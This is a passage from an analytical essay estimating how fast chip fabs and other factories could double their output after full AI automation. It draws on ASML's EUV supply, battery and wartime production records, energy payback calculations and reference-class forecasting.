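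Capacity for the newest processes, 2 nanometres and below, is growing much faster. SEMI expects it to rise from less than 200,000 wafers a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 in 2028, doubling in about 27 months or less. But each new process starts from zero, so this is another growth rate from a small base. Chipmakers can also supply part of the growth by refitting older lines, as TSMC is doing by converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips. So the broader category is a better measure of how fast fabs multiply.

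### One maker of the critical machine

Leading-edge fabs print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). According to ASML's *Financial performance*, it sold 44 standard machines in 2025, plus four of a newer type that prints finer detail. ASML (2026) planned capacity for about 65 standard machines in 2026 and 30 per cent more in 2027, and was studying a further 30 per cent increase for 2028. If it achieves all of this, its yearly output of standard machines will double about every 27 months between 2025 and 2028.

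In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand of our customers" (RTTNews, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026). ASML is looking for ways to expand further in 2028.

New fabs depend on the number of EUV machines in use. Ignoring retirements, this stock grows each year by the number of machines ASML delivers. If, for illustration, chipmakers had 300 machines at the end of 2025, deliveries of 65, 85 and 110 over the next three years would bring the stock to 560 by the end of 2028, a doubling time of 40 months. Doubling the stock in 2026 alone would take 300 new machines, almost five times ASML's planned output for that year. In the long run, the stock can grow only as fast as annual deliveries do. If deliveries grow by 30 per cent a year, the stock eventually doubles every 32 months.

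ASML, in turn, can't finish machines faster than it receives their parts, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for all of them. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. A few slow suppliers could limit ASML's output even if the rest expanded quickly, and so could their own suppliers of glass, lasers and measuring equipment.

The delays add up if each company waits for firm orders before it expands. If a mirror maker, a machine maker and a chipmaker each need two years to expand, and each waits for the one before to finish, the chips arrive after six years. If all three start together, they need little more than two. To start together, the companies have to rely on a demand forecast, which is easier when a single owner or AI planner controls the whole chain.

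Fabs can loosen the limit by getting more from each machine. ASML (2025) expected to supply 30 per cent more new EUV capacity that year than in 2024 with about the same number of machines, because each was faster. Its next model, due in early 2027, will process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Upgrades to machines already in fabs also add capacity without a new building. These gains are too small to double capacity every year without many more machines.

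### Why the records might carry over

Of the three kinds of factory, display plants are the most like chip fabs. Both use cleanrooms and lithography, and in both, engineers raise yields by finding one source of defects after another. Build times are similar too. BOE took a little over two years to reach volume production in Hefei, close to the historical average for fabs. If display plants and fabs take about equally long to build, chip capacity must grow slowly mainly because chipmakers start too few fabs.

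Caution explains much of this, because a chipmaker that overbuilds is left with idle machines worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* reports that Wei said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI chips would last. TSMC plans capacity with its customers at least two to three years ahead, using a system that SemiWiki quotes it as calling "disciplined". It also used to stop adding capacity for a process once it had reached a target, and dropped that practice only in 2026, for its 3-nanometre chips.

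Weak demand has also held the industry back. SEMI (2023) expected expansion to slow that year because customers were buying fewer memory and logic chips. TSMC's operations generated about 699 billion Taiwan dollars in the first quarter of 2026, and it spent half of that on plant and equipment, so a shortage of money was not the problem then. Battery makers, by contrast, needed large amounts of outside money.

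When demand did surge, the industry responded quickly. ASML's output of standard EUV machines rose by only 5 per cent in 2025 but was on course to rise by nearly half in 2026. An increase that large within a year suggests the slow growth before it was partly a choice. But it may also have used up spare capacity, in which case ASML couldn't repeat it every year.

Many uses don't need leading-edge chips. SEMI (2024) forecast total world capacity of 33.7 million wafers a month for 2025, counted as if all were 200 millimetres across. On the same basis, the advanced capacity in the table comes to about 2.2 million, or 7 per cent. The other 93 per cent includes capacity for chips that control motors, manage power and read sensors, all of which a robot needs. This older capacity is growing slowly. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) projects that fabs using 200-millimetre wafers will expand by 3 per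 cent in 2026, although copying these fabs would require no EUV machines.

Chips made with older processes could also run some of the AI. Chipmakers can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV by printing each layer several times on an older kind of machine. ASML expected to ship about 130 of these older machines in 2026. Computers built from such chips would need more electricity and silicon to do the same work. This might be worthwhile if advanced chips were scarce, especially if power plants were faster to build than EUV machines.

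### Why they might not

The supply of EUV machines is the clearest reason to expect fabs to multiply more slowly. Battery makers could buy from many equipment firms, so no single supplier limited how fast the industry grew. Chipmakers can buy EUV machines only from ASML, and Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* reported that customers had booked nearly all its EUV capacity through 2027. In April, TSMC's Wei said that the company was trying hard to get equipment sooner and that supply was still very tight. Caution may explain why chipmakers grew slowly in the past, but it is no longer the main limit on those that want to grow now.

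A rival could in principle build its own EUV machines, but it would need mirrors, light sources and software that took ASML and its partners decades to develop. Human engineers would therefore take a long time to do it. AI engineers with access to the designs might copy the whole supply chain much faster. No industrial record shows how much faster, because so far only ASML has made these machines for volume production.

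Engineers at leading-edge fabs also learn slowly from trials. In Binder's model, an advanced wafer takes 90 days to go from blank silicon to finished chips, compared with one to three weeks for most manufactured goods. If engineers need the result of one trial before starting the next, they can run only about four a year, or about 12 if AI shortens the cycle as much as Binder assumes.

Fabs can partly work around the wait. They start new wafers every day, so they can test many changes at once, and they can run a wafer through only the steps being tested. But some faults show up only in a finished chip, so a fab would still learn more slowly than a battery plant with equally good engineers, however much of their know-how AI could copy.

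Automating the fab itself would save little money directly. McKinsey's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* estimates that equipment makes up about 35 per cent of the long-run cost of making chips and materials another 25 per cent. Utilities and construction account for 10 to 15 per cent each, leaving 10 to 20 per cent for labour and maintenance together. But much of the equipment's price goes to paying people at ASML and its suppliers, so automating the whole supply chain could lower costs a lot.

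### Binder and his commenters

In the comments on Part 1 of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader thought chips would likely be the main limit, and had in mind doubling chip production every year with current technology. Binder thought chips would not be the bottleneck, even under pessimistic assumptions about cost, because they make up a small share of the capital required. But he was estimating how fast an economy could grow once it had the right mix of industries, while the reader was more concerned with what would happen before then.

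Binder conceded that he had not studied chips in detail and that one of his broader industries could contain a hidden bottleneck. The reader still doubted that money could buy such fast expansion, but accepted that chips might become the limit only after the fourth doubling. Another commenter asked whether the claim was about leading-edge chips or all chips, since EUV would be hard to expand quickly but older processes might not be.

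Binder is right that chips take up a small share of resources. The $149 billion that companies planned to spend on 300-millimetre equipment in 2026 is little more than a tenth of one per cent of the world economy's output. But a small share doesn't make a product easy to replace. Vaccine plants stood idle for lack of filters and plastic bags, which were a tiny part of a vaccine's cost. Because chips take up so small a share, an automated economy could afford to pay ASML and its suppliers many times today's prices to expand. The main disagreement is over how much faster they would expand as a result.

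The answer also depends on how much computing each automated worker needs. Binder's central estimate, taken from Joe Carlsmith, is that 10^15 operations a second can match a human brain. Because computers can run around the clock, a server with eight processors could replace about 130 workers. Replacing America's roughly 160 million workers would take about 10 million processors. If each wafer yields 40 processors, that would require 250,000 wafers, which the world's advanced fabs could make in about a week at their 2026 capacity. This excludes memory chips, which would need their own wafers.

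At that figure, chips would not limit the first few doublings. After four doublings, an economy with 16 times as much labour would need about three and a half months of 2026 chip output. If each worker needed ten times as much computing, that would rise to nearly three years of output, and the reader's guess about the fourth doubling would look reasonable. At a hundred times as much, the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, replacing the original workforce alone would take nearly two years of output. Binder agrees that a thousandfold increase, which lies beyond that range, could slow growth a lot, though he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

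The most useful evidence for narrowing the dispute would be measurements of how much computing AI systems use to do whole jobs and how well they run on chips made without EUV. Binder could also separate advanced chips and lithography machines from the larger industries in his tables, then check whether the economy still doubles in a year.

ASML's customers want more machines than it can make and are already asking about deliveries for 2029 and 2030. If its output still grows by only 30 per cent a year over the next two years, that would suggest that extra money does little to speed up this supply chain. TSMC is preparing 3-nanometre fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, with volume production due between early 2027 and 2028. Their ramps should show how quickly the best chipmaker can copy a fab when the process is already established.

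### How much slower?

The display record gives build times but no reliable doubling time for the industry. A fab takes 1 to 1.5 times as long to build as a display plant. For doubling times, battery plants are the best available stand-in, since they were also large, new factories serving a growing market. World battery manufacturing capacity doubled every 22 to 25 months from 2020 to 2025.

Before full automation, leading-edge fab capacity should take about one and a half to three times as long to double as display or battery capacity. The top of the range uses the doubling time of 54 to 64 months from SEMI's forecast. The bottom assumes that chipmakers keep buying every machine ASML can deliver, which gave a doubling time of about 40 months in the illustration above. Government money and priority orders might move the ratio towards the bottom of the range, but fab capacity would probably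 still take longer to double than display or battery capacity while a single company makes the machines.

After full automation, a ratio between one and two seems reasonable. Delays inside the fab explain only a small part of that range. If a fab takes about two and a half years to build and then ramps up steadily over 18 months, its effective lag is about 2 years. A display plant that takes two and a quarter years to build and 12 months to ramp up has an effective lag of about 1.6 years. In the lag equation, that difference lengthens a doubling by about a tenth if capital is as productive as in Binder's economy, and by at most a quarter if it is far more productive. The rest of the range allows for the machines' supply chain.

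Leading-edge fabs would probably take about twice as long to double as display plants while ASML's suppliers were still expanding, and less than that once AI systems could build and run copies of the suppliers' plants. If automated display plants doubled every 12 months, fabs might take about 24 months for their first doubling and 12 to 15 months for later ones.

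## Is the fastest recorded case an upper bound?

The fastest past expansion is not a strict upper bound, because a later one could be faster. It could still be a practical bound if a faster case is very unlikely, which depends on the kind of expansion. Past records are a rough but useful limit for industries that people run, and a better one for leading-edge fabs that people still build. The first doubling of a whole automated economy would probably be slower than the record too, though for other reasons. The record doesn't limit later doublings at all.

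### How often should records fall?

Suppose an analyst has measured n past expansions and knows nothing that sets the next one apart from them (statisticians call such cases exchangeable). Each of the n + 1 cases is then equally likely to be the fastest, so the chance that the next one will be the fastest is 1/(n + 1). With three past cases the chance is 25 per cent, and with ten it is 9 per cent. With Denain and Rivière's six military cases it is 14 per cent. The analyst would need 99 past cases to bring it down to 1 per cent.

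The chance of a new record is higher if several new expansions are coming. With n past cases and m new ones, the chance that at least one new case is faster than every past case is m/(n + m). With ten of each, that chance is 50%.

The chance that a new case beats the record also depends on how the analyst found the earlier cases. If three well-known expansions are the fastest of thirty, then n is thirty and the chance falls from 25 per cent to 3 per cent. Batteries are well known partly because they grew fast, so 25 per cent would be too high for a typical industry. On the other hand, American tanks, fighters and rubber all expanded in the same war under the same government, so they are less informative than three unrelated cases.

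Even when the formula applies, it gives the chance of a new record but not how much faster it would be. The new record might be 5 per cent faster than the old one or five times as fast.

### Would earlier bounds have held?

One way to test the claim is to treat an old record as the bound and check whether later expansions broke it. For COVID-19 vaccines, the old record could be wartime penicillin. Penicillin isn't a vaccine, which weakens the test, but it was also a biological product that governments urgently wanted.

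| Earlier record | Doubling time | Later expansion | Doubling time | Did the bound hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin output, 1943–1944 | 2 months | COVID-19 vaccine output, April–December 2021 | 5 months | Yes |
| Penicillin output, 1944–1945 | 6 months | COVID-19 vaccine output, April–December 2021 | 5 months | No |
| Lithium-ion battery sales, long-run trend before 2015 | 24–36 months | World battery output, 2021–2023 | 19 months | No |
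| Vehicle battery output, 2014–2020 | 15 months | Vehicle battery output or demand, 2020–2023 | 16–17 months | Yes |

The two bounds that held came from industries that were very small when the count began. Such bounds are safe but not very useful, since hardly anyone would expect a large industry to keep doubling every two months. The two tighter bounds failed, though not by much. Allowing for doubling times a third shorter than the record would have been enough in both cases.

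The battery test sets the bound somewhat too low, because it uses a long-run average, which hides the fastest years. The industry may well have grown faster in some three-year period before 2015 than it did from 2021 to 2023, especially in the 1990s, when it was very small. Four comparisons are also too few to show how often such bounds fail. But they suggest that, for human-run industry, the fastest recorded growth from a similar starting size is a roughly correct limit, given a generous margin.

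### What energy researchers do with past growth

Energy researchers also use past growth to judge whether some technologies can grow as quickly as plans to stop climate change require. The simplest method is to cap growth at historical rates. *Minimum-regret hydrogen supply chain strategies to foster the energy transition* (2024) does this for hydrogen in European heavy industry, on the grounds that such rates "do not appear to change significantly over time". It also cites earlier findings that energy models tend to overestimate how fast new technologies spread.

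A cap on the growth rate makes early investment very important, because the capacity that can be added each year depends on how much already exists. In one model, Europe needed the capacity to make about 9.6 million tonnes of low-carbon hydrogen a year by 2030, or it risked missing its later targets.

Aleh Cherp, Jessica Jewell and other researchers have compared the growth that climate plans require with how fast wind and solar power grew in individual countries. That comparison works for technologies that many countries have built, but it wouldn't have worked in 2022 for green hydrogen, which is made by splitting water with renewable electricity in machines called electrolysers. The world had about 600 megawatts of electrolysers in 2021, and climate-neutral scenarios needed 6,000 to 8,000 times as much by 2050.

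Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply*, therefore borrowed growth rates from other technologies. If C is electrolyser capacity in a given year, b the annual growth rate and M the size of the market that year, their model gives the next year's capacity as

C(t + 1) = C(t) + b·C(t)·(1 − C(t)/M(t))

Capacity grows at about the rate b while it is small compared with the market, then more slowly as it catches up with demand. The model was run 10,000 times, each with a starting capacity and a growth rate drawn at random from ranges judged plausible.

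For ordinary growth, they took b from wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, when both grew fastest in percentage terms. Growth averaged 39 per cent a year worldwide (doubling about every 25 months) and 50 per cent in the European Union (doubling about every 20 months). For emergency growth, they used cases such as American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. The emergency cases averaged 126 per cent a year (doubling about every 10 months).

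The model's results depended heavily on the choice of past cases. The EU's estimated chance of reaching its goal of 100 gigawatts of electrolysers by 2030 was 0.2 per cent with ordinary growth and 49 per cent with emergency growth. The fastest ordinary growth was therefore a near-certain upper bound only as long as policy stayed ordinary.

COVID-19 vaccinations grew so much faster than the other emergency cases that Odenweller and colleagues left them out of the distribution, citing their very different circumstances and product. This is reasonable when forecasting electrolysers, which are large machines that need new infrastructure. But vaccinations had already exceeded a bound based on the remaining cases. Excluding cases that exceed a bound requires a good reason to think that the next case won't resemble them, and full automation would be at least as unusual as a pandemic.

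So far, the forecast that hydrogen would remain scarce looks right. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (2024) describes a large shortfall in 2022 and 2023 between the projects companies announced and those they completed. By 2023 the gap was almost 4 gigawatts. But this is little evidence about the upper bound, because hydrogen never came near it. In Carbon Brief's *Can green hydrogen grow fast enough for 1.5C*, the researchers describe annual doubling as "unprecedented for energy technologies", and hydrogen's slow growth doesn't show whether a thriving industry could achieve it.

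The fastest percentage growth that solar power recorded before 2010 was a good upper bound on its later growth rate worldwide, but yearly installations rose to many times their pre-2010 record. Absolute growth can rise while percentage growth slows, because the industry is larger. An industry that grows by 60 per cent from 10 units adds 6, while one that grows by 25 per cent from 1,000 units adds 250.

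Forecasters can also mistake a temporary slowdown for a permanent limit. Odenweller and colleagues warn that if researchers fit an S-shaped curve to past data and estimate its upper limit from that data, the estimate depends heavily on the last few years. A recession or a cut in subsidies can then look like the end of growth. The same caution applies to battery factories, whose annual additions stopped rising in 2024. A limit on the percentage growth rate is more likely to last than a limit on how much an industry can build in a year.

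### Why automation breaks the comparison

The 1/(n + 1) formula stops working once we know something about the next case that affects its speed, such as that it will be fully automated. Within one industry, full automation would mostly make growth faster, since robots would end the shortage of skilled workers and AI could copy know-how between plants. An automated industry is therefore more likely to beat the record than the formula suggests. With hundreds of industries expanding, it would be surprising if none did.

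A whole economy is harder to expand quickly than a single industry, because it has no larger economy to supply it. Its growth is also limited by its slowest essential industry, however fast the others grow. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder finds that energy production cannot double within two years of full automation, even if the economy reinvests everything it can. Battery factories doubled in less than two years between 2020 and 2023, and wartime tank production doubled much faster.

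So an automated economy's first doubling would probably be slower than the fastest recorded case, because the economy would start with too few machine makers and metal plants. This limit has little to do with what people achieved in the past. If a country had built up those industries in advance, its first doubling could be faster than the record.

### Are insects a fair model?

A limit on the speed of later doublings has to come from outside human industry, and Davidson and Hadshar looked for one in living things. A fruit fly takes about seven days to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies can therefore become about 200 in eight days, which means the population doubles in little more than a day. Rats, their more cautious example, double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar left out bacteria, which can double in hours, because something so simple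 may be unable to build complex machines.

A fly is a poor model of an industrial system, mainly because it doesn't make its own materials. It eats sugar and protein that other organisms have produced, as if a robot factory received finished motors, chips and steel for free. Wartime tank production likewise grew quickly because others supplied what it needed. Rats have larger bodies and brains, but they also eat what other organisms produce, so their population growth isn't a safe estimate for a whole economy.

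Algae come closer, since they live on sunlight and simple chemicals. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* that the fastest kinds double every couple of hours in good conditions. But algae can't generate electricity, keep a large structure stable or move energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy. Davidson and Hadshar themselves point out that flies have a further problem. Nobody can program a fly's brain, so it couldn't follow arbitrary instructions to start building something else.

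### How fast could energy production double?

Energy gives a better limit, because every factory needs it. The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce as much energy as building it used. If making a solar panel takes 100 megajoules and the panel produces 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if energy were the only constraint, the number of panels couldn't grow faster than a continuous rate of 10% a day, or one doubling about every week.

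With today's technology, this limit is tight. Binder estimates that in an all-electric economy running on current solar panels, power generation would take about 1.6 years to produce as much electricity as was used to expand it, directly and through its suppliers. Electricity output then couldn't double in less than about 13 months, and the whole economy would take about 17 months to double. With fossil fuels, the whole economy could double in about seven months. American tank and rubber production doubled faster than either during the war, so an automated economy using present-day methods would not grow faster than some industries already have.

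With better technology, expansion could be faster than the fastest recorded case. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3* gives a central range of four to eight months, using only methods that exist or once existed. Four months is already faster than the wartime averages for American tanks and rubber, though not faster than penicillin output grew from its tiny base in 1943.

For more advanced technology, Binder designed a solar power system that takes as little energy as possible to build. Today's panels are heavy because they have to survive decades outdoors. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel has to last only long enough to help make its replacements, so his lasts one year. It is a plastic film of about 100 grams per square metre that machines roll out over the ground and staple down. Batteries that use iron ore store energy for the night, and aluminium cables carry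 power 1,000 kilometres.

Building the whole system takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt of average power. One watt is one joule a second, so the system generates that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

The factories that make the panels and cables take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy most factories are new, so their cost is spread over less output. Binder captures this by adding a term that rises with the growth rate g, measured per day:

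payback time = 10.4 + 154g

Growth cannot be faster than one divided by the payback time. Setting the two equal gives

154g² + 10.4g − 1 = 0

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing time to process materials and build the factories raises the doubling time to 16 days. The shortest doubling time ranges from about ten days to a month across four versions of the design, with up to 12 days of transport and waiting at each link in the supply chain.

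This estimate has weak points. The system needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at large scale, and a battery catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. Binder also used the AI model Claude to help with the design and to estimate how much material each factory needs. But even if the factories took four times more energy to build than estimated, the doubling time before delays would rise only from 13 days to 21.

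Unlike a past record, the energy calculation is also the right kind of argument for an upper bound, because adding robots, chips or anything else an economy needs can only make growth slower than the calculation allows. The calculation could still be too pessimistic if someone found a lighter design. Makers of iron and aluminium already come within a factor of about two of the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, so most of the room for improvement is in using less material. Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days for nanotechnology that does all its work locally and needs no long cables.

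For an economy with a power grid, weeks are a more credible limit than the fruit fly's one day. That is still far faster than any large industry has ever grown. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could plausibly hold growth back more than energy, so the true limit may be much slower.

### How many doublings are left?

An economy may reach its maximum size before it gets near its maximum growth rate. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (Hein and Rudelle, 2020) argues that thermodynamics limits the size of the world economy even after carbon emissions stop, because using energy releases heat. This limit allows fast doublings but restricts their number.

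Davidson and Hadshar try to work out how fast robots would be multiplying by the time they reached such a ceiling. They estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run about 10^14 humanoid robots, a billion times the number ever made, which allows thirty doublings. If robots get easier to make as their numbers grow, at rates seen in other industries, a doubling time that starts at one year would fall to a few days on their cautious assumptions, a few hours on their middle ones and less than a second on their most aggressive ones. A doubling time of less than a second is impossible for anything that has to recover the energy used to make it.

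The main problem is that the figure of thirty doublings applies to humanoid robots, which are still very rare. As Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, the calculation leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, which might improve more slowly. These also start from a much larger base. If panels covered all the land on Earth, Binder's design would produce about 6,000 terawatts, only eight doublings from the roughly 18 terawatts the world uses now. If costs fell at the rate Davidson and Hadshar give for the economy as a whole, the growth rate would double after every three doublings in size, and eight doublings would cut a one-year doubling time to about two months. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that growth on Earth might end before it reached the speeds that physics allows.

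### Leading-edge fabs

For fabs, the usual argument for an upper bound is based on difficulty, not on the number of recorded cases. If a fab is harder to copy than a battery plant, and both rely on people, then fabs shouldn't multiply faster than battery plants did at their fastest. Battery capacity doubled every 18 to 21 months from 2020 to 2023, while SEMI forecasts that advanced chip capacity will double every 54 to 64 months. Chipmakers would have to expand about three times as fast as forecast to exceed this bound.

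TSMC can ramp up production quickly and has ample money, but neither would help it much while ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines. This is the most convincing of the four versions of the claim, provided that people still do the work.

After full automation, fabs might still be slower to copy than battery plants, but the old battery record would no longer be an upper bound for either. Binder's energy calculation hints at how demanding chips could be. His solar power system needs simple silicon chips to control its power converters. A plant making these chips would take 151 days to use as much energy in production as went into building it, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelter. The chips account for about 1 per cent of the energy used directly to make the system, but 11 per cent of the energy attributed to building the factories.

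Designers can sometimes avoid a slow process. Binder rejected silicon carbide, the usual choice for such converters today, because its crystals grow too slowly. He used ordinary silicon instead and accepted a magnetic core 2.7 times as heavy. Leading-edge processors have fewer such substitutes, and Binder says their supply chains are harder to analyse from basic physics than energy is. The battery record is therefore a reasonable upper bound on fabs until AI and robots can build lithography machines. After that, there is no comparable physical estimate to replace it.

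## What prior do the records support?

The records support a rough prior that, in the first years after full automation, the output of ordinary advanced factories would double about every 15 months and that of leading-edge fabs about every 23 months. These figures are based on five past expansions and on judgements about how expansion in an automated economy would differ. They illustrate how to get from the records to an estimate, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

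### Forecasting from similar cases

The inside view is a forecast from the details of the case, and the outside view is a forecast from the record of similar cases. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Inside vs. outside view* cites Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) for this distinction. The paper describes a team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was designing a school curriculum and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, he recalled that about 40 per cent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

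Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large construction projects overrun, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. A planner chooses a class of finished projects that resemble the new one, uses the distribution of their results as a starting forecast, then adjusts for how the new project differs. If comparable railways had typically cost 40 per cent more than planned, the planner would start by adding 40 per cent to the budget. The British government adopted the method as policy, according to the You On AI Encyclopedia's *Reference Class Forecasting*.

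Some experimental evidence supports teaching people to forecast using the outside view. The team that won an American government forecasting tournament ran a randomised trial of a one-hour training module, as described in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The training improved accuracy, but it also covered probability and common biases, so the trial doesn't show how much the outside view contributed.

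### Which class does an industrial explosion belong to?

The reference class problem is that any new event belongs to many classes, which can give very different answers. If an industrial explosion is one more stretch of economic growth, the natural record is the world economy since 1900, which has grown by about 3 per cent a year and doubled every 20 to 30 years (Davidson, 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). If it is a factory boom, the battery record suggests a doubling time of about two years. If it is a wartime mobilisation, the doubling time is nearer one year. Classing it with self-copying organisms can give a doubling time of days.

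In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk website, 2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI 2027 scenario, objects to how people use such comparisons. He is responding to an argument that because nobody has seen advanced AI take off, any attempt to understand it must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thinks this is backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

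He lists eight things that people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses of the term involve a reference class. The other uses benefit from the reputation of reference-class forecasting, which is based on work with larger samples and closer comparisons. He wants people to name the method they use, and to call a comparison with a few loosely similar cases an analogy.

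The experience of Kahneman's curriculum team gives only limited support to the common argument that people forecast so badly from details that even a poor reference class improves their estimates, because the team had a very good class in other curriculum teams. When the choice of class can move the answer from days to decades, forecasters can pick whichever class gives the answer they already favour.

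By Kokotajlo's standard, the five expansions used here are closer to an analogy than a reference class, especially since three of them took place in the same war. The calculation is still worth doing because it shows which assumptions matter most and lets readers change any they disagree with.

### Choosing the cases

The table includes only growth that lasted at least two years in industries that had several full-sized plants at the start, and it counts each product only once. The battery entry covers all five years of the boom, because using only the best three would bias the result.

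| Expansion | Doubling time of output (capacity for the first row) | In the class? |
|---|---|---|
| World battery plants, 2020–2025 | 22–25 months | Yes |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 16 months | Yes |
| US aircraft, 1939–1944 | 15 months | Yes |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 13 months | Yes |
| US tanks, 1941–1943 | 8 months | Yes |
| World vehicle batteries, 2020–2023 | 16–17 months | No, part of the same battery boom |
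| US fighter planes, Second World War | 8 months | No, already counted under aircraft |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 30 months | No, the growth figure is doubtful |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 5 months | No, started from almost nothing |
| US penicillin, 1943–1945 | 2–6 months | No, started from almost nothing |
| COVID-19 vaccines, April–December 2021 | 5 months | No, too short and mostly in existing plants |
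| Display plants | unknown | No, only build times are available |

The five range from 8 to about 24 months, with a median of 15. If the next expansion is exchangeable with these, the chance that it falls within that range is (5 − 1)/(5 + 1), or two in three.

The military records probably overstate how fast an AI-driven expansion would be, because tank and aircraft makers converted existing plants. The battery record probably understates it, because battery makers lacked customers. We have no reason to expect these biases to cancel exactly.

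### Adjusting for automation

None of the five industries was automated, and all bought supplies from a larger economy. Each adjustment in the table multiplies the doubling time, so a number above one means slower growth.

| Adjustment | Central value | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every industry expands at once | 2 | 1.5–3 | Suppliers have to grow too, and few plants are free to convert. In the two-industry example, an industry with outside materials grew almost three times as fast as the whole economy. |
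| Full automation | 0.5 | 0.3–0.8 | The rushed schedule for a repeat bacteria plant was about half the normal length. Road builders with a bonus finished only 30 to 40 per cent sooner, while round-the-clock work could in theory save two-thirds of construction time. |
| Complexity, for fabs only | 1.5 | 1–2 | Trials take longer, and one company makes the critical machine. |

For ordinary advanced factories, the central estimate is 15 × 2 × 0.5 = 15 months. This equals the original median only because the two round factors, 2 and 0.5, happen to cancel. For leading-edge fabs, multiplying by 1.5 gives 22.5 months.

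The spread is harder to calculate. Multiplying all the slow ends together gives 58 months for ordinary factories, and multiplying all the fast ends gives less than 4, but either result would require every uncertainty to go the same way at once. If the uncertainties are independent, we can instead express each slow end as a multiple of its central value, take logarithms, and add the squares:

√[(ln 24/15)² + (ln 3/2)² + (ln 0.8/0.5)²] = 0.78

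The slow end is 15 × e^0.78, or about 33 months, and the same method gives a fast end of about 6 months. For fabs, the range is 9 to 52 months. Like the range of past cases, these are roughly two-in-three ranges, so the true figure has about a one-in-three chance of falling outside each one.

Even the slow end of the range for ordinary factories, a doubling time of 33 months, is fast by historical standards. It means growth of nearly 30 per cent a year, about Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth" of the world economy.

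### Changing the assumptions

| Change | Ordinary factories | Leading-edge fabs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 23 months |
| Drop any one of the five cases | 14–16 months | 21–23 months |
| Use only the battery record | 24 months | 36 months |
| Halve the whole-economy slowdown (from 2 to 1.5) | 11 months | 17 months |
| Halve the gain from automation (from 0.5 to 0.75) | 23 months | 34 months |
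| Halve the adjustment for fabs (from 1.5 to 1.25) | 15 months | 19 months |

Dropping any one case barely changes the estimate, because the middle three are close together. The estimate could still be wrong, since all five cases could share the same bias. Someone who thinks wartime governments have too little in common with commercial robot makers would drop all four military cases, which would raise the estimate by more than half.

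The adjustment for automation matters more than any single case, and it also has the weakest evidence, since no automated industry exists.

### What about failures?

All five industries in the class succeeded in expanding, and people rarely compile growth rates for expansions that failed. Adding one industry that tried to expand and never doubled would raise the median doubling time of the six cases only to 15.5 months, though the average would become infinite. The added failure would have a larger effect on the slow tail. The next case would have a one-in-seven chance of being the slowest of the seven, so a forecaster should allow roughly that chance of another failure.

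More failures would have a larger effect. If three industries in eight had failed, close to the share of curriculum teams that gave up, the median and the adjusted estimate for ordinary factories would both be 20 months.

Including a slow-growing product can also widen the range of doubling times without changing the central estimate much. Denain and Rivière find that production of robotic arms doubles about every 98 months. Adding robotic arms leaves the central estimate at about 15.5 months but moves the slow end of the range from 33 months to nine years. Leaving them out is reasonable if weak demand explains their slow growth, because an industrial explosion would remove that limit. But if parts or precision work limited their growth, leaving them out makes the prior too narrow.

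Figures for world battery capacity already reflect Northvolt's collapse, so adding Northvolt as a separate case would count it twice. If one new plant in ten failed completely, the industry's growth rate would fall by about a tenth, and a 15-month doubling time would become nearly 17 months.

The prior also assumes full automation. A forecaster should account for the possibility that full automation never arrives by giving it a separate probability, rather than by lengthening the doubling time.

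### AI 2027 and AI 2040

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fast industrial explosion run by superintelligent AI. In the scenario, special economic zones in America and China make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. Without trade, the zones' economy would double in about a year, but it grows faster because it can trade with the human economy.

The doubling time rests on analogies, one of which is that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The AI 2027 notes estimate that Tesla's Shanghai plant weighs about 600,000 tons, assuming the same weight per square foot as the 365,000-ton Empire State Building. The plant makes around 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it would produce its own weight in about five months. But much of the cars' weight comes from suppliers as steel and finished parts. Weight is also a poor measure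 of how hard something is to make, since a ton of car bodies takes far less work than a ton of lithography machines.

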